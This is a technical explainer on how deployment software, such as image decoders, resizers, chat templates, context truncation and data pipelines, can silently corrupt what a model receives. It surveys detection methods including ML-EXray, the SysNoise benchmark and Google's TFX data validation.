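# Detecting Input Corruption Introduced by the Deployment Wrapper Around an AI Model

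## How input reaches a model and how it can be changed on the way

When a user sends a photo or file to an AI model, other software opens it, converts it, trims it to size, combines it with instructions and earlier messages, and passes the result to the model. The *deployment wrapper* is all the software between the source of an input and the model: preprocessing code, the code that assembles the prompt, the serving software that runs the model on its hardware, and the layers that connect the model to tools. The wrapper turns the *source input*, which a user, file, sensor or tool supplies, into the *delivered input*, which the model receives.

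The input a user sends and the input the model receives nearly always differ, but most differences are harmless. *Input corruption* is a difference that removes or alters information the task needs, so whether a change counts depends on the task. A shrunken photo of a dog still shows its breed, but may no longer show the phone number on its collar tag.

A fault is a *signalled failure* if the wrapper reports it with an error, a status or a notice. In an *unsignalled failure*, the wrapper reports nothing and the input looks normal. For example, the model might receive half of a conversation in the same format as a complete one, and it may answer as if nothing were missing.

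### One request, step by step

Suppose a user photographs the rating plate on a boiler, attaches the long service manual as a Word file, and asks an AI agent whether the manual covers this boiler and what a new pump costs. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can call tools, which are programs such as a web search or a database lookup. This agent will need a parts database to find the pump's price.

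The photo arrives as a JPEG, a compressed format that the wrapper must first decode into a grid of colour values. Different software libraries produce slightly different grids from the same file. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between the systems used to train models and those used to run them, traces part of the difference to the inverse discrete cosine transform, the calculation that turns the stored frequencies back into pixels. Some libraries use a faster version that reduces image quality somewhat. Some hardware decoders also convert the image to a video colour format that uses only 12 bits per pixel, and converting it back to red, green and blue does not exactly restore the original values. A person would probably see no change, but a model trained on one decoder's output can lose accuracy on another's. This is a case of *training-serving skew*, a difference between the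 data that trained a model and the data it gets in use, which often arises because different code processed them. The mismatches in the benchmark, which also include differences in how hardware performs the model's arithmetic, lowered image classification results by up to 9.97%.

Decoding can also lose whole parts of a file. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to images for its Claude models, Claude receives only the first frame of an animation and none of an image's metadata. It therefore does not receive the date and place that a phone stores with a photo.

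The wrapper next resizes any image that is too large. A model receives its input in *tokens*, each of which is a piece of text or a patch of an image. For Claude a patch is 28 pixels square, so an image uses ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens, with each division rounded up. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the wrapper picks the largest size that keeps the image's proportions and stays within two limits, one on the longer side and one on the number of tokens. The limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens from Claude 4.7 onward, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for other Claude models. If the boiler photo measures 3840×2160 pixels, a newer model gets it at 2576×1449, with 45% of its pixels, and an older one at 1456×819, with 14%. The wrapper also shrinks an image whose sides are short enough if it uses too many tokens. An A4 page scanned at 1075×1520 pixels uses 39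 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so an older model gets it at 924×1307. Small print, such as the boiler's serial number, is the first detail to become hard to read.

The manual is a Word file, so the wrapper extracts only its text, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, and the wiring diagrams are lost. If the manual were a PDF, the wrapper would supply an image of each page along with the text, as Anthropic's *PDF support* describes, although PDFs of more than 1,000 pages also lose their pictures. Extraction can also scramble the order of text. For example, a program that reads straight across a two-column page will mix lines from the two columns.

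The wrapper now has a question, an image and a body of text, but a language model can only continue a single sequence of tokens. A model's *chat template* is the code that turns a list of messages and tool descriptions into one sequence in the format the model learned to read. The template adds control tokens that mark who is speaking and where each message ends, and these differ between models. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which makes a widely used library for running open models, compares two models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, that mark the speakers' turns differently. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Smaller errors, such as adding the special start and end tokens twice, also reduce quality. If the code leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.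 These errors leave every word of the question intact, but the model loses the information about who said what and whose turn it is.

All of this has to fit into the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for older ones. Instructions, messages, images, documents, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's answer all count toward that total. If the manual is too long, Anthropic's programming interface rejects the request with an error. OpenAI lets developers choose what happens with a setting called truncation. The default, "disabled", makes an oversized request fail with an error, while "auto" drops items from the beginning of the conversation, where the boiler photo would be by the end of a long exchange. Chat applications may also discard the oldest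 messages first, or replace earlier messages with a summary, which can omit details such as the part number from a discussion about pumps.

Finally the agent looks up the price. It issues a *tool call*, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. A program runs the tool, and the wrapper passes the output to the model as the *tool result*. Many agents use a common standard for this, whose format is defined in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). A result can hold text, images, audio or structured data (values in named fields that a program can check), along with a flag, isError, for a call that failed. The standard distinguishes a failed call, such as one with a date in the wrong format, from a faulty request, such as one that names an unknown tool. The software on the agent's side *should* pass the error from a failed call to the model, and *may* pass on the error from a faulty request,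 so the model may not receive every error. The flag also doesn't show when the wrapper has cut off a parts list halfway, because the call succeeded.

Tool results also change form. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of the code of 22 popular tool servers, found that ten send their data only as prose or similar text, without its original structure. Another eight send only text that a program could turn back into structured data.

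### Five kinds of change

| Kind | What happens | Example from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Part of the source never arrives | The diagrams in the Word manual |
| Reduced in detail | The content arrives at lower resolution or precision | The photo of the rating plate |
| Reordered | The parts arrive in a different order | A two-column page that software read straight across |
| Reformatted | The same content arrives in a different form | Database fields that a server turned into prose |
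| Replaced | Something else arrives in the content's place | A summary in place of earlier messages |

These kinds of change overlap, since a summary also reduces detail, but sorting them is useful because different kinds need different checks. Counting pages or characters, for example, will detect missing content but not a change of order.

A wrapper can also replace part of the input with a placeholder. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the published code of a Central Kurdish text-to-speech system. The code replaces unbroken strings of nine or more digits with a placeholder and never restores them, so the placeholder reaches the model as literal text. One of the placeholder's characters is not in the model's vocabulary. A single vocabulary lookup would expose any fault that introduces such characters.

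### Deliberate changes and bugs

The Kurdish placeholder reached the model by accident, but resizing is a deliberate decision about money and speed. At full allowance, the 3840×2160 photo uses 4,784 tokens on a newer Claude model and 1,560 on an older one. Anthropic puts the price of a thousand such images on Claude Opus 5.5 at about $19.

Companies usually describe their deliberate changes in documentation written for developers. The boiler's owner will not have read the rule about 28-pixel patches. Even a developer who has read it may not notice when a new source of images or a switch to another model brings resizing back. Anthropic says this is why it offers an optional setting that makes the interface reject an oversized image and report the largest size that would fit. By default, the interface still shrinks the image. As with OpenAI's truncation setting, a developer can choose with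 one line in a request whether a loss is signalled.

Bugs are undocumented and can last a long time. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how practitioners turn machine-learning prototypes into working products, found that reduced coordination between teams created the conditions for data errors that never broke the pipeline but gradually made the model less correct and spread into business decisions. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, explain why such errors are hard to catch. Engineers cannot measure a model's accuracy as it runs, because the correct answers arrive late or never. They instead compare the statistics of incoming data with those of the training data, often with a separate test for each of thousands of variables, and get more alerts than anyone can act on. The *false alarm rate*, the share of sound inputs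 that a check wrongly reports as faulty, is too high for these checks to be useful.

A more direct method, which needs no correct answers, is to run the same source input through a *reference pipeline*, a trusted implementation of the same processing, and compare its output with what the model received. This works for bugs but not for deliberate losses, such as shrinking a photo, because the reference pipeline would shrink the photo too.

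The distinction hardly matters to the boiler's owner. If the agent guesses wrong about an unreadable serial number, the owner gets the wrong pump, whether a budget or a mistake made the number unreadable.

### Why the model is badly placed to notice

An engineer can compare the source with the delivered input, but the model has only the delivered input. It usually has no copy of the original, no record of its size, and no checksum (a short code, computed from a file, that changes if the file does). A sharp photo of a small label and a shrunken photo of a large one can produce the same grid of pixels, so the model can't always tell from the pixels whether an image was shrunk.

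According to Anthropic's instructions for coordinates, when a developer asks Claude where a button or a table is, Claude answers in pixels of the resized image. A table corner at (462, 653.5) on the shrunken A4 page is at (537.5, 760) on the original scan, and the developer has to do the conversion because the model doesn't receive the original dimensions. Similarly, only two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, receive a running count of the tokens left in their context window.

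Some damage leaves traces that a model can notice, such as a sentence that stops in the middle or a reference to a missing diagram. But these traces are accidental, and a conversation may contain none if its ten oldest messages were removed whole.

### Worse answers, noticing and telling

Researchers need separate measurements for whether a damaged input makes the model's output worse, whether the model detects the damage, and whether it reports the damage to the user. They can measure the first by comparing the model's answers to the intact and damaged inputs. Evidence of detection has to come from the model's written reasoning, behaviour or internal states. Researchers can check whether the model told the user by reading its reply.

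Experiments by Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, suggest that a correct answer is poor evidence that the input was sound. They damaged the questions and passages they gave to five language models by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their spelling or inserting irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, most of all with deleted and replaced words, but the models still often gave the right answer. Garg and Beck saw the same recovery in small networks trained only on clean number sequences, so it does not depend on training with damaged text.

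They also found that a simple classifier could predict whether the answer would be wrong from the network's state after its first layer, before the model had written anything. It scored 0.78 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, so some information about a coming error is present early on. This falls well short of the model noticing a problem in any useful sense, because the classifier was separate from the model and predicted wrong answers, not whether the model would mention a problem. The damage also left traces in the text, whereas a file can go missing without leaving any.

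### Faults that leave the input intact

Some faults in the wrapper do not corrupt the input. In August and early September 2025, Claude users reported worse answers, which Anthropic traced to three overlapping bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises them. The company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), reports that a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to that model. A server misconfiguration disturbed the choice of output tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers. The third bug, in the compiler that translates the model's code into instructions for the chips, could exclude the most probable next token from consideration. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5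 for almost two weeks.

In all three cases the text of the request was intact. The faults lay in serving the model or producing its output, so they fall outside input corruption, even though serving software is part of the wrapper. To users they looked much like input corruption, because answers got worse intermittently and no error explained why. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a company explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The company also said that privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could examine. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed reports from users with helping to find and isolate the bugs.

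A complaint that the answers have got worse is therefore not enough to locate the fault. Someone has to capture the delivered input and compare it with the source. In these three cases the two would have matched, and investigators could have moved on to the servers.

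## Preprocessing errors in image classifiers on phones and other devices

An image classifier assigns a picture one label, such as "lemon" or "school bus", from a fixed list. Its delivered input is a small grid of numbers, and researchers know the correct label for each test picture, so they can change one preprocessing step and count how many more labels the model gets wrong. Several groups did this between 2018 and 2023. Most used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and measured *top-1 accuracy*, the share of photos for which the model's highest-scoring label is correct.

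An image classifier has no output for reporting a problem with its input, because it only scores each label for any grid of pixels of the right size, and none of the labels is for a damaged picture.

### From photo file to model input

*ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical Android app that takes a picture from the camera, extracts the red, green and blue values, resizes the picture to the model's input size, converts the values to the model's input format, and runs the model. The app's developers usually did not train the model, but they have to reproduce the preprocessing used in training, often without documentation or an easy way to check the result.

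Colour conversion is one reason correct libraries decode the same JPEG differently. The file stores a brightness value (Y) and two colour values (Cr and Cb) instead of red, green and blue. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) compares the conversion formulas of two popular libraries. The Python Imaging Library calculates red as Y + 1.402 × (Cr − 128), and OpenCV as Y + 1.403 × (Cr − 128). For a pixel with Y = 100 and Cr = 169, the results are 157.482 and 157.523, which round to 157 and 158. Both results are acceptable because the JPEG standard does not require decoders to produce exactly the same output.

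Resizing can greatly change an image's pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each new one, while bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of four and bicubic resizing uses sixteen. When an image shrinks a lot, all three can skip most of the original pixels, turning fine patterns into coarse ones that were never in the scene, an effect called aliasing. Averaging over the whole area that each new pixel covers reduces aliasing.

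Libraries also implement the same resizing method differently. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, used nearest-neighbour resizing to shrink an artificial 6×6 image to 3×3. The result was entirely black with Pillow and entirely white with OpenCV. They designed the image to exaggerate the effect, and ordinary photos differ far less between libraries.

Some models also need the image cropped. The standard preprocessing for Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, keeps the central 87.5% of the image and then resizes it to 299×299 pixels. The order of the colour channels matters too. OpenCV returns them in the order blue, green, red, while models built with TensorFlow or PyTorch usually take red, green, blue. The pixel array has the same shape in either order, so using the wrong one raises no error.

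Orientation depends on the camera as well as the software. Many cameras store the pixels as the sensor recorded them and add an EXIF orientation tag, which records in the file's metadata how to turn the picture. Software that ignores the tag delivers portrait photos sideways. Reading the tag is not always enough. *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (2024), a study of image direction in digital forensics, found 22 cameras that set the tag and others that stored rotated pictures without one.

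### A scale error in numbers

The last step before the model runs is *normalisation*, which converts pixel values from the 0 to 255 scale to the range used in training. For Inception-v3, the wrapper subtracts 127.5 from each value and divides by 127.5, which gives numbers from −1 to 1. Other models take numbers from 0 to 1, so the wrapper only divides by 255. If a developer uses this simpler formula for a model that needs −1 to 1, the model receives only values in the upper half of that range.

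| Pixel value | Correct input | Delivered input | Pixel value that the delivered number stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −1.0 | 0.0 | 127.5 |
| 51 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 153 |
| 204 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 229.5 |
| 255 (white) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 255 |

A pixel of value p has the same effect on the model as a correctly processed pixel of value 127.5 + p/2. Black becomes mid-grey, white stays white, and the contrast between any two pixels halves, so the model in effect receives a washed-out photo. Qiu and colleagues point out that recognition still seems to work but is much less accurate.

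A range check would miss this error, because every number the model receives lies between −1 and 1. Checking that some of the numbers are negative would catch it, since almost any real photo contains pixels darker than mid-grey, which should become negative numbers.

### How ML-EXray locates a fault

Without special tools, engineers who suspected a preprocessing error had to record outputs operation by operation and compare them with those of another pipeline, which they had often written themselves. According to Qiu and colleagues, this could take weeks or even months. Their tool, ML-EXray, automates the comparison.

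To use ML-EXray, a developer adds one call before the model runs, one after it, and others around any preprocessing step they suspect. The app then logs the outputs of those steps, along with speed, memory use and sensor readings such as the phone's orientation. ML-EXray also runs the same pictures through a reference pipeline on another computer and compares its accuracy with the app's.

If the phone does worse, ML-EXray compares the outputs of each *layer*, one of the successive calculations that make up the model. It divides the root-mean-square difference between the two outputs by the range of the layer's values, to make layers with large and small values comparable. If the difference is large at the model's input, the preprocessing is at fault. A jump after a particular layer points to that layer instead. For example, an 8-bit version of the classifier MobileNet v2 produced useless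 output on a phone, and the difference jumped at the second layer. This exposed a bug in an optimised operation of TensorFlow Lite, the software that ran the model.

Short tests called assertions then check for possible causes. For instance, if two preprocessed pictures differ, one assertion swaps the red and blue channels in the phone's version and compares the pictures again. If they now match, it reports that the channel order was wrong. The comparison has to allow for small differences, or it would treat pixel values of 157 and 158 as a mismatch.

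A preprocessing check took four lines of code with ML-EXray and 25 without it, and logging added at most 3 milliseconds per picture. Recording every layer was much slower and produced files of 44 to more than 400 megabytes, so it was better suited to investigating a problem than to everyday use.

### What each error cost

Qiu and colleagues measured the damage by introducing one error at a time into several classifiers. In *MLModelScope*, Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on six classifiers, using the whole ImageNet validation set. Their platform, also called MLModelScope, runs a model from a text file (a manifest) that lists each preprocessing step in order, so they could change one line and keep everything else the same.

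| Error | Accuracy lost, Qiu and colleagues | Accuracy lost, Dakkak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% | – |
| Central crop left out | – | 0.14–2.01 points |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% | 11–14 points |
| Values from 0 to 1 in place of −1 to 1 | Up to 20% | – |
| Picture turned by 90 degrees | 21–39% | – |

The cropping losses come from the results table in *MLModelScope*. The paper's text gives a larger range, 1.45% to 7.5%, which does not match the table. Inception-v3 lost the least without the crop, and the small classifier MobileNet lost the most.

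Rotation did the most damage, although a person would notice it at once and most of the models had been trained on randomly rotated or flipped pictures. Swapped colours did less harm when an object could be identified by its shape, but a lemon is hard to recognise when it appears blue. Dakkak and colleagues call such faults "silent errors" because the model runs normally and may be wrong on only some inputs.

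The damage also depended on the task. For models that locate objects in a picture, wrong colours or scale lowered the usual accuracy measure by up to 4%, while a different resizing method lowered it by only 0.1%. In one text classifier, Qiu and colleagues found that converting the input to lower case drastically changed the model's internal representation but did not change its accuracy on film reviews. A difference between two pipelines therefore does not prove that the model does its task less well, which is why ML-EXray compares accuracy first.

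### Benchmarks of small mismatches

Two related benchmarks tested subtler differences than swapped colours or sideways photos. These differences arise when a developer replaces one correct library with another. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-S by processing ImageNet with three decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and six resizing methods (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic, each in Pillow and OpenCV). They varied the decoder while keeping the resizing method fixed, and then did the reverse.

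ResNet-50, a standard classifier, scored between 77.38% and 77.41% with the three decoders. With a fourth decoder, Nvidia's DALI, it scored 78.14%. Resizing made a larger difference, with scores from 76.73% to 78.00%. The score of the smallest MobileNetV2 model in the test varied by about two points.

*SysNoise* extended the test to four decoders, eleven resizing methods and a conversion to a video colour format and back. MCUNet, a tiny model for microcontrollers, had the largest combined loss among the classifiers, at 9.97 points. Changing the resizing method alone caused it to lose 4.02 points on average and 9.31 at worst. ResNet-50 lost an average of 0.98 points to decoding and 0.75 to resizing. Input differences account for only part of its combined loss of 3.95 points, which also includes the effects of changes to the model's own calculations.

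Larger models in the same family usually lost less accuracy, which is a problem for phones and other small devices, where developers need small models. No type of model was the most robust to every preprocessing change. Swin Transformers, a newer design, lost only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average when the decoder changed, but about one point from the colour conversion, which barely affected ResNet-50.

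The accuracy loss also depended on which resizing method the model had seen in training. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures resized with Pillow's bilinear method scored 76.57% with that method and 72.09% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. A ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method scored at least 74.87% with all six methods. Mix training, which picks a resizing method at random for the training pictures, kept accuracy between 75.79% and 76.44%. The test covered only methods that were in the mix, so it does not show how the model would handle a new one.

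The ImageNet-S and *SysNoise* results are not independent evidence, because the two share some authors and their tables for mix training are identical. Their results differ on adversarial training, which trains a model on pictures altered to mislead it. On ImageNet-S, it made models less sensitive to the resizing method, though the strongest version cut accuracy to about 53%. In *SysNoise*, it increased the losses from resizing and decoding. Neither benchmark tests swapped colours, a wrong scale or rotation, which were the most damaging errors in the ML-EXray experiments.

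### Why ImageNet-C does not test the wrapper

Wrapper errors happen after the camera takes the picture and can affect a clear photo. A developer might look at a model's score on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, but it simulates problems such as blur, noise, snow and frost, which arise in the scene or during capture.

Experiments in *SysNoise* suggest that tolerance of corruptions such as blur and weather does not carry over to changes in preprocessing. Several training methods designed to protect models against blur and weather made ResNet-50 less sensitive to a change of decoder but more sensitive to a change of resizing method. TENT, which adjusts a model to its inputs while it runs, had set a record on ImageNet-C, but it made ResNet-50 more sensitive to both changes. The average accuracy loss rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points for a change of decoder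 and from 0.75 to 4.67 for a change of resizing method. *SysNoise* suggests that TENT's adjustment does more harm than good here because the wrapper's changes are much smaller than those TENT was designed to correct.

The wrapper can also affect the result of a blur test. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested three models that take pictures and text and shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels. Blur and noise added to the full-size picture barely changed how often the models' answers followed the image, but the same levels had a clear effect when added after shrinking. A model may therefore seem to tolerate blur because resizing has removed most of it.

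### What later work confirmed or changed

The early experiments used classifiers that are now old, but libraries still resize images differently. In *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, Shocher (2026) found that current libraries follow different rules for smoothing an image before shrinking it. For example, Pillow's bicubic method widens the area it samples when the image shrinks, but OpenCV's does not. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image-loading software, turned this smoothing off in two libraries, but some of their rounding and cropping could still differ from the other libraries'.

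Shocher also shrank pictures from 2,047 to 255 pixels, either in one step or in five. In practice, an app may shrink a photo before upload and a server may shrink it again. The classifier's top label changed for 2% of the pictures with Pillow's Lanczos method and for up to 44% with a cubic method from the scikit-image library. The test did not check whether the labels were correct. Random noise of the same overall size often changed at least as many labels, so the classifiers were probably sensitive to small changes in general.

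Not all differences between phones come from the wrapper. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images received different labels on different phone models. File compression and processing inside the camera both contributed, but a comparison that starts from the saved file cannot detect the camera's contribution.

Preprocessing can account for much, but not all, of a model's error on a new device. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a model trained on hospital ultrasound on images from a cheap handheld probe. When the images were resized without keeping their proportions, the model underestimated every head circumference, by 49.45 mm on average. Letterboxing, which keeps the proportions and fills the remaining space with a border, cut the average error to 16.59 mm. But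 even the best preprocessing left a 6.9-fold gap between the devices.

Rotation also remains a problem. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested models that reconstruct a 3D scene from several photos. A few rotated photos made every model worse at estimating the cameras' positions. Nothing in the usual pipeline reliably detected the rotation, and each fix solved only part of the problem.

Unlike a classifier, a language model that accepts images could tell the user that a photo is sideways, but in *RotBench* (2025), leading models of the time struggled to distinguish specific angles of rotation. Resizing alters an image's pixels, and *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) explains that in newer models, even a slight change in size can also change how the model divides the image into pieces. Hosted vision services add another resizing step.

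### When the reference is wrong

Comparing a pipeline with a reference misses any mistake that both contain. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that app developers often have no reference and must write one themselves, with the same gaps in their knowledge that caused the original error. The team therefore supplied references for popular models. The same comparison can test companies that host a language model, if the tester has a trusted copy of the model to run.

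Experienced researchers make these mistakes too. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026), a study of commercial image generators, reports that the team's own loading code ignored the EXIF orientation tag, so 28 of the 100 pictures in its pilot experiments had the wrong orientation. The team had to correct the code in 13 places and process all 28 pictures again. If the team had used the old loader as a reference for testing an app, an app with the same fault would have passed.

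A reference also has to match the preprocessing used in training, even if that preprocessing was unusual. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) describes a model that estimates the cloudiness of water from phone photos. Its code ignored the orientation tag, so the model was trained on sideways Samsung photos. When the researchers rotated photos from a Huawei phone to match, the average error fell from 6.978 to 6.457 units. The improvement was small, perhaps because cloudy water looks much the same whichever way the photo is turned. A reference that set every photo upright would have followed the EXIF standard but given the model pictures unlike those it was trained on.

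One way to test a reference is to check whether it reproduces the accuracy that the model's developers published. Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues (2018) did this for six classifiers in *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?*. Five came within 0.04 points of the published figure, which would rule out most of the errors described above. Inception-v3 scored 0.36 points below its published figure. Leaving out the crop lowered that model's accuracy by only 0.14 points, so the comparison could not have shown whether the crop was right.

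Developers can also build preprocessing into the model, which leaves fewer steps in the app to check. EfficientDet, a model that locates objects in images, does this, and Qiu and colleagues note that it makes errors in the app less likely. The app's developer no longer has to guess the right scale, but a model that receives decoded pixels still depends on other software to read the image file and turn the picture the right way up.

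## Google's data checks for models in production

Engineers can run a phone app's photo through a reference pipeline because one program does most of the processing. Models that rank apps or detect card fraud instead take a row of separate values, called *features*, such as the user's country, the time of day and the number of times an app has appeared on screen. These values may come from many databases and logs, and often no single program can reproduce the whole row. Google's engineers therefore check statistics of the data a model receives against a written description of valid data and against the model's training data.

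### Fifteen years of outages

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of Google's largest and oldest continuous machine-learning pipelines. They sorted the outages by whether the cause lay in machine learning and whether it lay in the system being distributed, meaning spread over many computers that have to coordinate. Most outages had ordinary software causes that had more to do with distribution than with machine learning.

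*Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), the notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of the study's 96 failures (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning. In some, the software that schedules jobs made an error. In others, the data pipeline joined data from several sources incorrectly or used the wrong data structures. McGlohon (2021), a Google colleague, summarises the same study differently in *Demystifying ML in Production*, with 30% of failures "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". The remaining 36 failures in the course notes are 37.5% of the total, not 30%, so the two summaries may define ML failures differently.

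Neither figure measures how often inputs were corrupted, because wrapper faults can be classed either as ordinary software failures or as specific to machine learning. A bad join, which corrupts the input, counts as an ordinary software failure, but so does an overloaded server, which leaves the input intact. The course notes class a change to the training pipeline that nobody copied to the live one as specific to machine learning. The record also covers only outages that somebody noticed, so it might omit an unsignalled failure that made predictions slightly worse for a year.

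Even when engineers notice a change in the data, they may wrongly attribute it to a change in the outside world. According to the course notes, a large percentage of apparent shifts in user behaviour on monitoring dashboards come from internal errors, such as missing values filled in incorrectly or features that the training and live code calculate differently.

The correct answers arrive sooner for some products than for others. A recommender system can record within minutes whether someone clicked, but a bank's customers typically have one to three months to dispute a card payment. A fraud model with a damaged input could let fraudulent payments through for that long before its measured accuracy fell.

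### Missing features in the Google Play store

In *TFX*, Baylor, Breck and colleagues (2017) report the harm done by one case of training-serving skew. TFX is Google's platform for training and deploying models, and one of its first users was the recommender system on the home page of Google Play, the Android app store. The store held more than a million apps, too many to score for every visitor, so the system first retrieved a short list and a ranking model then scored each app on it.

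Google Play's engineers compared the logs of live requests with training data from the same day, so that a change in what people wanted from the store would affect both sets. A few features were always present in the training data and always missing from the logs. The ranking model had apparently learned to rely on values that it did not receive in production. It could still score each app, so no error appeared.

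The team then ran an A/B experiment, which shows some visitors the old version and others the new one. Removing the skew raised the rate of app installs from the store's main landing page by 2%. This result is stronger evidence than a change in test accuracy because it measures the repair's effect on real visitors. Baylor and colleagues do not say which features were missing or for how long.

Skew can also arise when every feature is present. Many models need text values converted to numbers, which the wrapper looks up in a table. Suppose the table used in training gives Brazil the number 17, but an outdated table on the live server gives it 18. The model then receives a valid number for the wrong country. TFX prevents this by exporting the conversion steps as part of the trained model, so training and live use rely on the same version. Exporting these steps cannot restore a value that another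 system failed to supply.

Another Google team, whose product collected customer feedback within apps, found a feature with values that appeared in live data but never in training. Separate code had produced the two sets of data, using camel case (capitals inside the text) for training and lower case for live data. The team added a step that converted the training values to lower case, and the model measurably improved. Lower-casing had not affected the accuracy of the film-review classifier in the ML-EXray experiments, but "NewYork" and "newyork" are separate entries in a lookup table.

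### A written description of sound data

The TFX component that checks for such errors became TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV). In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argue that input errors can cancel out any gain from a faster or more accurate algorithm, and that data deserves as much care as the algorithm.

TFDV checks data against a *schema*, a file that lists the properties each feature should have. The table shows the main kinds of schema rule, with examples from an app store.

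| Rule | Example | Fault that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The number of impressions is an integer | A server sends it as text |
| Presence | At least 99% of rows have a country | A log stops recording countries |
| Number of values | Each row has exactly one app category | A join attaches two categories to one app |
| Domain | The category is one of a fixed list | A server sends "game" in place of "GAMES" |
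| Range | The user's rating lies between 1 and 5 | A new source rates apps out of 100 |

A schema can also allow for planned differences. The correct answer, for instance, has to be present in training and absent in live use.

Writing rules for hundreds of features by hand would take a long time, so TFDV drafts a schema from the training data. Users are expected to review this draft, which TensorFlow's guide calls "best-effort". The review matters because the draft would treat a fault already present in the training data as normal. For example, if a tenth of the training rows lacked a country, the inferred rule could allow the same share of missing countries in live data.

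When data breaks a rule, TFDV describes the anomaly and proposes a schema change that would permit it. This is convenient if the store really has added a category, but if the new category is a typo, accepting the change stops the alert and leaves the error in place. Baylor and colleagues want teams to treat data errors like bugs in code, and their system lets a team file an anomaly as a bug and track it until somebody resolves it.

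Zinkevich and colleagues also use the schema to test the training code, by generating artificial records that obey the schema and running the code on them. Suppose the code takes the logarithm of a price, which works only for numbers above zero, but the schema allows a price of zero. The generated records will probably include a zero and expose the problem before a real record, such as one for a free app, triggers it. The team then has to fix the code or tighten the schema's rule. The test can find disagreements between the code and the schema, but not mistakes they share.

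### Comparing training data with live data

A value can obey every rule and still turn up far too often. TFDV therefore also compares how often each value occurs in two sets of data. For features with separate categories it can use the *L-infinity distance*, the largest change in any one value's share:

d∞(p, q) = maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of value i in the training data, and qᵢ is its share in the live data. Suppose the parser, the code that reads the raw records, fails on 30% of them regardless of country and writes "missing" in their country field.

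| Value | Share in training | Share in live data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| India | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Brazil | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| "missing" | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The largest difference is 0.30, so a threshold of 0.01 triggers an alert. The engineer who reads it can see which value changed and by how much. Baylor and colleagues list this kind of clarity as a design principle. They contrast an alert that a value is outside its range, which anyone can understand, with an alert that the KL divergence (a measure of the overall difference between two distributions) has passed some limit.

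The result depends on how the parser fails. If it leaves the field empty in 30% of rows, the comparison covers only the rows that still have a country. The countries' shares of those rows remain 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so the distance is zero and the distance check alone would not raise an alert. TensorFlow's list of anomalies includes a separate presence rule for this case, which would fire if the schema required a country in more than 70% of rows.

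The threshold matters as much. Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* describes a version of the check for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with a default threshold of 0.3. TFDV alerts only when the distance exceeds the threshold, so a fault that corrupted exactly 30% of the rows would not trigger an alert. The function also does not check a schema, so no domain rule would catch the unexpected word "missing". Developers can set a lower threshold for each column.

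For numerical features, TFDV uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each distribution lies from the midpoint of the two:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

BigQuery offers this measure for categories as well. With logarithms to base 2, the parser fault scores about 0.17 on it, compared with 0.30 on the L-infinity distance, so the two measures need different thresholds. TensorFlow's guide says that choosing a threshold usually takes repeated experiments and domain knowledge.

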